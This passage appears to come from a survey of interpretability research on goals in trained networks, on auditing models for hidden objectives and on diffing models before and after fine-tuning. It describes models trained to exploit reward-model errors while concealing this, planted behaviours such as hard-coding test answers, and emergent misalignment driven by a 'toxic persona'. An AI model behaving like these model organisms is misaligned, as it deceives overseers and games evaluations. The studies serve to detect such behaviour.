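Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) came close to this standard in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a 5×5 area at the top right of the maze. In tests, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top right.

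In mazes where these two routes split, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. Three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although it makes no difference to an agent that has to walk around walls. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. One could also describe the behavior as a habit of approaching cheese that looks close.

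A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations that works like a map of the maze. Eleven of these channels are active where the cheese is. To test what they do, the researchers replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The eleven channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, along with a little other information.

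The researchers then chose a place in the maze and set one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value there. The network often went to that place and ignored the real cheese, though it was much harder to steer to some places than others. In small mazes with no cheese, the probability of taking the right step towards the chosen square averaged 0.647, or 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. At 0.695 per step, the network would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, though it could still arrive by a detour. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other cheese circuits that the researchers didn't find.

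These edits redirect the network, but they may change its information about the cheese rather than its goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. To find the goal itself, they would have to trace how later layers turn the cheese's position into moves.

This method worked less well on the network's unintended goal. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the network go there more often, but subtracting the vector didn't make it go there less. This is a pity, because a safety check is mainly meant to find unintended goals.

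### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the rules. They would call its computation planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

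They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the square in one layer, but did far better than probes that used the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate, as expected if the network uses the extra time to plan.

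For the causal test, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same end. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They compared the probes' vectors with random ones of similar length. In the table, the two routes are for the agent to walk in "agent" levels and for a box in "box" levels.

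| Edited layer | Agent levels | Agent levels, random vectors | Box levels | Box levels, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, so the smaller differences are less certain than they look. But the layer 3 edits leave little doubt that the agent acts on these plans.

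In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a separately trained network of the same design and found that they could identify its plans without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 directly represent where boxes or the agent will move. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the box channels changed the next move as intended 86.3% of the time, and editing the agent channels did so 53.2% of the time. Edits based on probes succeeded 82.5% of the time for boxes and 20.7% for the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also relied on channels that only correlate with the plan.

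They could also trace much of the planning to the weights. The network applies small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square:

1. Some kernels mark the first squares of possible paths, next to boxes and next to targets.
2. Others extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight paths more strongly than turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative activation, which spreads back along a path and erases dead ends.
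4. Where paths compete, the directions suppress each other until the strongest one remains.

If a box has a clear corridor to a target on its right, for example, "push right" becomes active beside the box and beside the target, and the two ends of the path grow towards each other. The researchers used this understanding to help the network, which had trained only on 10×10 boards, solve a 40×40 level. They multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, which keeps long paths stable. Four other networks with different random starts had the same kinds of kernels. The account is still partial, and the researchers could not label 21 of the channels.

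Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They add that its values differ from the reward it was trained on. The reward falls by 0.1 with every step, but the activations along a path don't fall with its length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one.

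This is the best example of a plan that researchers have followed from activations down to weights. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because the edits changed the route or the next move but not the destination. The goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to be built into the kernels that start paths at targets. If so, there may be no single variable that could be edited to give the network a different goal.

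### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network computes a probability for every move from a position in a single pass. It has 109 million parameters, about as many as GPT-2 small. It learned to imitate games in which an earlier version had used search, whereas the maze and Sokoban networks learned directly from rewards. Any look-ahead inside it may therefore be a compressed copy of that search.

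From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. The network is a transformer that treats each square as a token, so they could test whether it uses information about the follow-up before choosing the first move. They did this in several ways:

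- They patched in activations from a slightly altered board, one square at a time. Patching the square where the follow-up move lands lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average in layer 10, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square lowered them by only 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.
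- They found an attention head that often passes information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single attention weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.
- Other heads attend along the legal moves of a particular piece. Blocking them from using the follow-up's landing square lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles.
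- A simple probe predicted the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

These results show that the network uses look-ahead on puzzles of this kind, but they don't show how it calculates future moves. The puzzle selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, and the effects were weaker in the rest.

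*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applied Jenner and colleagues' tests to puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and reports that learned priors, the network's general expectations about good moves, can override look-ahead. So even a correct account of the planning circuit may not predict the network's move.

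### A goal from the prompt

Language models can also plan, at least over short stretches, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it chooses a rhyme before writing the line. Arghal and colleagues looked for something closer to a goal. They told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a text grid. Probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, along with several planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model wrote out its reasoning, its activations held less of the map and the longer plan and more about the next move.

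Some of the model's behaviour still looked like habit. It fetched the key and reached the goal every time a locked door blocked the way, but when there was a key and no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The model has read about many puzzles and may have learned from them that keys usually matter.

The probes show what information is available in the model, but they don't establish that the model uses it. The prompt also supplied the goal, so the experiment shows how a model represents a task it has been given and doesn't identify which goals it acquired in training.

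### The auditing game

To study goals acquired in training, researchers have used models that they trained to have a known goal. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. Reward models make systematic errors, and the researchers trained their model to exploit these errors and hide that it was doing so. For instance, it might add chocolate to a recipe where it doesn't belong, because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher scores.

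*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. It is hard to tell from one game which tools helped, because teams differ in skill and nobody can play again after hearing the answer.

In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had AI agents play the same game many times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the training data search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so these success rates may be too high.

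It is also hard to tell how much the network's internals contributed apart from the data. In the original game, the sparse autoencoder used for the interpretability audit was trained on the same documents that planted the objective. This may have given it features for the objective that an ordinary sparse autoencoder would lack.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and tried an ordinary SAE on it. They first trained the model on documents describing about 50 errors of reward models, then trained it to prefer answers that exploit those errors. They left five errors out of the second step, but the model learned to exploit those too. This suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits, although it had read about all the errors. After they finally trained it not to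 confess, automated questioning and two indirect ways of prompting it almost never made it reveal the objective.

One SAE feature was active when the model exploited quite different errors, for example by adding needless decimal places, recommending films or urging people to vote. It was also active on the documents about reward models. This makes it a good candidate for a variable behind the objective, but it is also active on chemistry and other technical text. It would pass the editing test only if suppressing it stopped the model from exploiting all these errors and left other behaviour intact. The researchers don't know whether finding the feature would have helped an auditor guess the objective.

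### Auditing 56 models

*AuditBench* covers many more cases. It trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, with two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. The agent could make ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was correct.

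With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. It did best with tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. With these tools, its success rate rose to 58.0% when the target continued raw text and to 53.2% when the target wrote the user's side of the conversation.

Tools that use a model's internals helped the agent only on some models. They helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then learned from examples not to confess, where the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When training also penalised confessions, the tools made the agent slightly worse than it was with chat alone. Steering models towards honesty lowered success to 22.3% overall, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

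SAEs did help in individual cases. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. On one of them, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 when it also had SAE features about regulation and governance. With two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The SAE showed the agent features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still didn't work out what the model was doing. The low scores of internal tools are therefore partly due to the agent, and a better investigator might get more out of the same features.

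Success in these audits also differs from finding a goal in the maze experiments, because the agent had to name a behaviour, not locate a variable that drives it. Many of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery or growing more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are closer to habits than goals, but a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a wish for users to become emotionally attached is closer to a goal.

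Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that *AuditBench* relies on narrow additional training, which changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, while a goal that emerges over the whole of training could be much more diffuse. Bricken and colleagues used their agents on Claude 4 models, in which nobody had planted anything. One agent found real behaviours, including a "spiritual bliss" state that the model tends to drift into, but it did so by holding hundreds of conversations.

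None of these studies found the circuits behind a general goal that a frontier model acquired in ordinary training. In the game-playing networks, researchers also knew what to look for, because the cheese, the boxes and the best chess moves are visible on the board. Someone searching a frontier model for an unintended goal would not have a ready list of candidates.

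## Can we read what a training update changes?

Researchers can calculate exactly how much a training step changes each weight, but they can rarely tell from those numbers how the step affects the network's behaviour. Comparing a network before and after further training works better, and has revealed features that make a language model misbehave across unrelated topics. Most of the successful comparisons involve short, narrow training, which leaves unusually clear traces.

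### One step of training

The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss L would rise as each weight increased. To lower the loss, a gradient step moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

Δw = −η ∇L

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step.

In reinforcement learning, the network has no correct outputs to copy. It gives each possible action a a probability π(a), picks one at random according to these probabilities, and receives a reward R. The simplest policy-gradient step ("policy" is the usual name for such a network) is

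Δw = η R ∇log π(a)

This makes the chosen action more likely, in proportion to the reward. Practical versions first subtract an average reward from R, so actions that did worse than average become less likely.

For small steps of either kind, one can estimate the effect on any measured quantity m, such as the logit of a particular word:

Δm ≈ ∇m · Δw

The estimated change in m is the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the rate at which m changes with that weight. Edge attribution patching uses the same approximation for activations, and both fail if the gradient changes a lot between the starting and ending values.

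### Cheese or corner?

Suppose a policy chooses a direction at a fork in a maze, using two cues. For a given direction, the first cue is 1 if the cheese lies that way, −1 if it lies the other way, and 0 if there is no cheese. The second cue does the same for the top-right corner. The policy multiplies the cues by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the products to get z, and goes that way with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). During training the cheese is always in that corner, so the two cues agree.

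Both weights start at 0, so the policy goes towards the cheese half the time. For this policy, the gradient of log π(a) with respect to each weight is (1 − π(a)) times that weight's cue, which is 0.5 here. If the policy goes towards the cheese, with R = 1 and η = 1, both weights rise to 0.5. The table shows how this step changes the policy in four kinds of maze.

| Maze | Measured choice | Before | After |
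|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese and corner in the same direction | Towards both | 50% | 73% |
| Cheese only | Towards the cheese | 50% | 62% |
| Corner only | Towards the corner | 50% | 62% |
| Cheese and corner in opposite directions | Towards the cheese | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the total for going to the cheese is w₁ − w₂. Its gradient is (1, −1), so the step changes it by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Further training can't change it either, as long as the cues agree. If the weights had started at 0.6 and 0.2, the difference would have stayed at 0.4, and the policy would have chosen the cheese in 60% of conflicts. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine which goal the policy learns. A single maze that separates the cues could have determined the goal. If the policy goes to the cheese there and gets the reward, the cheese weight rises from 0.5 to 1 and the corner weight falls from 0.5 to 0.

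A goal-relevant update changes which outcomes a network's computations favour across situations. The first step above is an example because it makes both the cheese and the corner more attractive in mazes the policy has never seen. This change can be read directly from the weights, but the reward can't be used to distinguish the cheese from the corner. An update that only made the policy better at spotting cheese in the dark might earn just as much reward without changing what the policy favours. Mini and colleagues' maze network was trained on similarly ambiguous mazes.

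### Why single steps are hard to read in a large network

The example is easy to read because each weight has a known meaning. The weights of a language model have no labels, and a training step can spread its effect over all of them. If the changes to a billion weights each add a billionth to m, the total effect is 1, but no single change stands out. The formula gives the total for any m, but a researcher has to think of the right m first. Because of superposition, changing the weights for one feature also disturbs other features with overlapping directions.

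Reading updates would be easier if each one changed only a few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters in ten language models and left the rest effectively the same. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices, and runs with different data or random seeds changed more of the same weights than chance would predict.

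The size of this subnetwork depends heavily on what counts as a changed weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counted a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its tensor. By this standard, reinforcement learning changed none of the weights in a model with 14.8 billion parameters, although many smaller changes together produced a new behaviour.

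Rounding can also make an update look sparse. Many training programs store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, in which a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so a change of 0.00001 is lost. In the first runs for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), this rounding left 77% to 98% of the weights unchanged. After the researchers fixed the problem, no more than about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. The experiments used supervised and preference training on small models, so they don't prove that rounding explains the result of Mukherjee and colleagues, but they are a good reason to check for rounding there.

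To find out which weight changes matter, a researcher can undo one part of an update, or keep that part and undo the rest. As with noising and denoising, the two tests can give different results, depending on whether the parts can replace each other or have to work together. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026) compared both tests and a third method, which describes weight changes in words, on fine-tuned image models. It concluded that the three methods answer different questions.

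### Watching circuits form

Researchers can save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and look for the same circuit in each one, rather than reading single training steps. They have done this most often with induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, induction heads make "B" more likely.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that induction heads appear during a short phase early in training, just as language models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Changing the architecture to alter when the heads could form shifted the timing of this improvement to match, and removing the heads from small models took away much of this ability. The evidence that induction heads account for the ability was weaker for large models.

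*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tracked the training of a small transformer that had to label an item by finding a matching example earlier in the input. Its accuracy stayed at about 50% for a while, then rose as induction heads formed in the second layer. Ablations at successive checkpoints showed that first-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training but not towards the end. Someone who studied only the finished network would have missed this temporary solution.

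Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, came closest to reading the updates themselves. They simplified the task and the transformer until they could prove that training moves the weights in only 19 independent directions. In experiments, three of these directions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the input length. This is a very complete account of how a circuit forms, but it required a specially modified transformer.

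A sudden improvement in accuracy can also hide gradual change inside a network. In the network that adds modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues found that the circuit for adding on circles was already growing before accuracy on new pairs of numbers jumped.

Researchers can use the local learning coefficient, λ, to follow training without knowing which circuit to expect. It measures how precisely the weights have to be set to keep the loss low. If V is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum, then for small ε, V shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight can take any value in the neighbourhood, so the area shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε and λ = 0.5. A change in λ during training can therefore indicate that the network has reorganised,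 even if the loss hardly changes.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) used a refined version of the local learning coefficient to track the heads of a two-layer transformer through five stages of training, which Hoogland and colleagues had described earlier that year. The model first learned pairs of neighbouring tokens, then longer and interrupted sequences. It then developed previous-token heads, followed by induction heads, and finally converged. The coefficient can show when something changed, but finding out what changed requires other experiments.

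### Fine-tuning often reuses what is there

Companies usually train a language model on a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on much smaller datasets. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues asked why fine-tuning on arithmetic made a model better at keeping track of entities described earlier in a prompt. They found that the model used the same circuit before and after fine-tuning, and that each group of attention heads in it kept the same role. The fine-tuned model had better information about the right entity's position, so it retrieved that entity's properties more reliably.

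*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) found a less direct kind of reuse. Models trained to reason at length often backtrack, for example by writing "Wait" and reconsidering a step. The researchers extracted a steering vector for backtracking from the activations of a base model without this training. Adding the vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not. So the direction already existed in the base model, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to a new behaviour. The researchers suspect that it represents something more abstract than backtracking.

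### What reinforcement learning adds to reasoning models

Companies train models to reason better by rewarding correct answers to problems in fields such as mathematics. Researchers disagree about whether this creates new abilities or draws out existing ones. The policy-gradient formula gives some reason to expect that it draws out existing ones, because a training step can only reinforce answers the model produces. Over many steps, though, the model may reach answers that it would almost never have produced at the start.

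Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on activations from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and all its later checkpoints. Separate autoencoders would have numbered their features differently, making them hard to compare. Only about ten features changed substantially, and the changes were largest in late layers. Training strengthened features for arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step, and weakened features for the things and units in the problem.

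Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5% to 17.5%. When Du and colleagues instead added the strengthened features to the original model, the share rose to 19.2%. In both cases, accuracy changed much less when they graded answers without regard to format. Most of the early gain therefore came from putting answers in a form that the grading program could read.

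Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy had risen from 30% to 40.8%, counting correct answers in any format. But the original model may already have been able to solve the newly solved problems. In a related model, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that it got wrong before the training and right afterwards. When given 64 attempts at each, the model from before the training solved all 29. They also found a small set of arithmetic features that the trained model needed, but adding these features to the original model recovered little of the gain. They think reasoning depends on an ongoing computation, which a fixed vector can't supply.

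Formatting explains much less of the gain in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026), a study of small models trained to play tic-tac-toe. Untrained models made to use the same format found the best move 0.4% to 8% of the time, compared with 27% to 76% for trained models. But the trained models still hadn't learned much about the structure of the game. They chose corresponding moves only about 57% of the time on boards that were rotations or reflections of each other.

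Sparse autoencoders showed a similar pattern inside the best model. In a middle layer, training made the stage of the game much more prominent and the player to move less prominent. The signal for strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, stayed weak. These measurements come from a projection that distorts distances, so the test with rotated and reflected boards is more convincing. Nagar and Tan conclude that training changed which of these concepts dominate, without adding or removing information about them.

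Other studies also found that a small part of the change can have a large effect. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) kept only a rank-1 part of the update (for a matrix, one column vector times one row vector). This recovered much of the improvement in reasoning, mainly by shifting the choice of a few critical tokens such as "But" and "Wait". Mukherjee and colleagues had found that the updates have nearly full rank, which is compatible with this result if most of the directions have little effect on the answer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that, at many layers, training a single steering vector with the rest of the model fixed can recover a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning.

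*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes a direct test of whether the base model already has the skills needed for reasoning. The base model writes the text, and a classifier taken from the reasoning model decides when to add a steering vector for a particular kind of reasoning. The closer this hybrid comes to matching the reasoning model, the more likely it is that training mainly taught the model when to use skills it already had. One weakness is that the researchers train the vectors to predict the reasoning model's next words, so the vectors may add some of that model's abilities.

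The answer may also depend on the starting model and the training problems. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that attention heads useful for reasoning emerge and disappear during reinforcement learning. In a Qwen model the changes stayed concentrated in a few places, while a Llama model came to use many more heads across its early and middle layers, perhaps because it started out weaker. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) distinguishes selecting a strategy the model already has from improving one. Showing the model diverse strategies beforehand encouraged selection, and harder training problems encouraged improvement.

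The evidence favours reuse, especially early in training. But Du and colleagues, Nagar and Tan, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues all worked with models of about 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Their results may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger.

### Personas behind broad misbehaviour

Reusing what a model already has can also produce harmful behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. One of these models, when asked for quick ways to make money, first suggested robbing a bank.

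To find out what had changed, they compared the model before and after fine-tuning, an approach known as model diffing:

1. They ran both versions on 44 test questions and recorded the average activation of each of the 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had increased and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model to see whether it caused misbehaviour, and subtracted the most effective ones from the misaligned models to see whether this suppressed it.
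4. They read the texts that most strongly activated the ten features with the largest effects.

The most effective feature, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally questionable characters. Several other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. In the models the researchers examined, the increase in the toxic persona's activation perfectly separated misaligned models from the others.

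Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many characters from its original training text. A villain is likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening the villain lowers the loss on bad car advice, but the villain also favours crime and controlling humans. This resembles the maze example, in which training strengthened every cue that fitted the reward. The toxic persona is therefore a good candidate for a goal-relevant change in a large language model, though it looks more like a collection of tendencies than a single goal. For example, adding the persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't make its factual answers less accurate.

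Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When the researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, it became more broadly misaligned. A reward is one number per answer and contains far less information than a written example, so it seems unlikely that the model learned a whole character from it. Some of the trained models referred to a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a stronger case that the persona predates the training. It extracts persona directions before any misaligned fine-tuning, then compares their effect with that of random directions.

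The toxic persona's activation could serve as an early warning of misalignment. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas misbehaviour appeared on the test questions only when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It was also higher in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks but scored 0% for misalignment on the test questions.

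Training on only about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code, and a similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. A model that behaves well on general questions may therefore still have a narrower problem.

Wang and colleagues call this a relatively easy case because they already knew what behaviour to look for, could produce it reliably, and compared two versions separated by only a brief fine-tuning. When they ranked features using the fine-tuning data instead of the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person could read a list that short, but the researchers hadn't found a way to check which of those features cause harm without first knowing the behaviour.

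### Crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder trained on the original model may lack features that appear only after further training. A crosscoder addresses this by learning one dictionary for both models. For each input it calculates a single activation fⱼ for every feature j, but uses two directions to rebuild the two sets of activations:

base activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + a constant vector

chat activations ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + another constant vector

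The chat model is the version fine-tuned for conversation. If dⱼ(base) is zero and dⱼ(chat) is not, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model. Researchers first thought many of these features were concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of the features that appear to be new in the chat model are artefacts of the crosscoder's training. The original training loss penalises the length of a feature's direction in each model, multiplied by the feature's activation. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, the feature's activation is 1, and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. For a chat direction of length d, the loss is (1 − d)² + d, which is lowest at d = 0.5. For a base direction of length d, it is (0.4 − d)² + d,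 which is lowest at d = 0. The concept then appears to be new, even though the base model represents it at 40% of the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, happens when the crosscoder represents a concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. The first feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, even though both models represent the concept.

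Minder and colleagues detect both problems by measuring how much a supposedly new feature helps to rebuild the base model's activations. A feature that is really new should score close to zero. Most of the original crosscoder's chat-only features failed this test in Gemma 2 2B. A version that keeps only the most active features and doesn't penalise length largely avoided both problems. Its chat-only features respond to, for example, false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings and various reasons for refusing a request.

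They then added groups of features to the base model's activations and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. For the first nine tokens they measured, the more chat-specific half of the selected features reduced the difference from the real chat model by 50%, compared with 6% for the other half. The whole dictionary reduced it by 78% on those tokens but by only 59% over full answers, where the part the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it could. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations when it finds a chat-only feature, which is a serious limitation for anyone trying to find out whether training created a new goal.

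Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using them this way to find differences that nobody thought to test for, but only as a first step before other checks.

### Narrow training is unusually easy to read

Much simpler tools can work well if the fine-tuning data covers only one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues fed random web text to a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference between its activations on the first five tokens. Translating this difference into words revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". Adding a multiple of the difference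 to the activations also made the model write text like its fine-tuning data.

The researchers tested 33 models, trained on things such as false facts, bad advice or a secret word. An AI agent that could see these results and ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The clear traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss with a slight, constant bias towards baking. Removing this bias made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and, in two of three models, better on unrelated text. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data made the agent fail in every setting, though some models then learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects,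 left few traces or none.

These findings make other successes with narrowly trained models less impressive. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for instance, reserves part of a crosscoder's dictionary for differences between the models. It found features that control the new behaviour in all ten narrowly trained models it examined, while an earlier method found them in six. As with *AuditBench*, this doesn't show that the new method would find a goal that emerged from months of varied training.

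In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a model to describe its own weight changes. They fine-tune many copies on known material, then train an add-on that makes a copy state what it learned. In two small-scale tests, models with the add-on accurately reported hidden behaviours and summarised new knowledge. But the training requires labelled examples of weight changes, so the method may not work for kinds of change that nobody has produced on purpose.

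### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Model diffing looks for what changed inside a network. Influence functions instead estimate which training examples are responsible. If training gives one example z slightly more weight, by an amount ε, the final weights shift, and a measured quantity m changes by about

Δm ≈ −ε ∇m · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on that example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. This is the earlier formula for a single step, with H⁻¹ in place of the learning rate to account for how the rest of the training data would pull the weights back.

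Suppose a model has one weight w, and its loss is the average of ½(w − x)² over the numbers 2, 4 and 9. Training sets w to their mean, 5. Here H is 1 and the gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4. Removing that number means ε = −⅓, so the formula predicts a change of −1.33. The true change is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate is rough because the removed number is a third of the data, and it would improve with a larger dataset.

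For a network with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that the network has reached a minimum of the loss, which large networks usually haven't. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* associates influence functions with an early line of research that mostly used small and medium-sized models.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) combines model diffing with a search for the training data responsible for misbehaviour. It compares a copy of a model fine-tuned on bad advice with another fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Changes that come from the field alone cancel out, and the features that differ most between the copies are candidates for the cause of the misbehaviour. Features that stand out in several fields get priority.

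A researcher who knows which features matter can choose a sensible m to trace back to the data, but the data may not contain the cause. In the maze example, every training maze strengthens both cues equally, so none influences the choice between cheese and corner. If the policy goes to the cheese when the two conflict, that tendency comes from its starting weights, and searching the training mazes would not explain it.

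## Is an artificial network easier to read than a brain?

An artificial network is far easier to measure. Researchers know every weight, can record every activation, and can repeat an experiment as often as they like on identical copies, while neuroscientists work with partial recordings from animals that all differ. But complete data doesn't guarantee understanding. When two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip whose wiring they knew completely, they learned little about how it works. Some methods for studying language models have the same weakness.

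### Complete wiring maps

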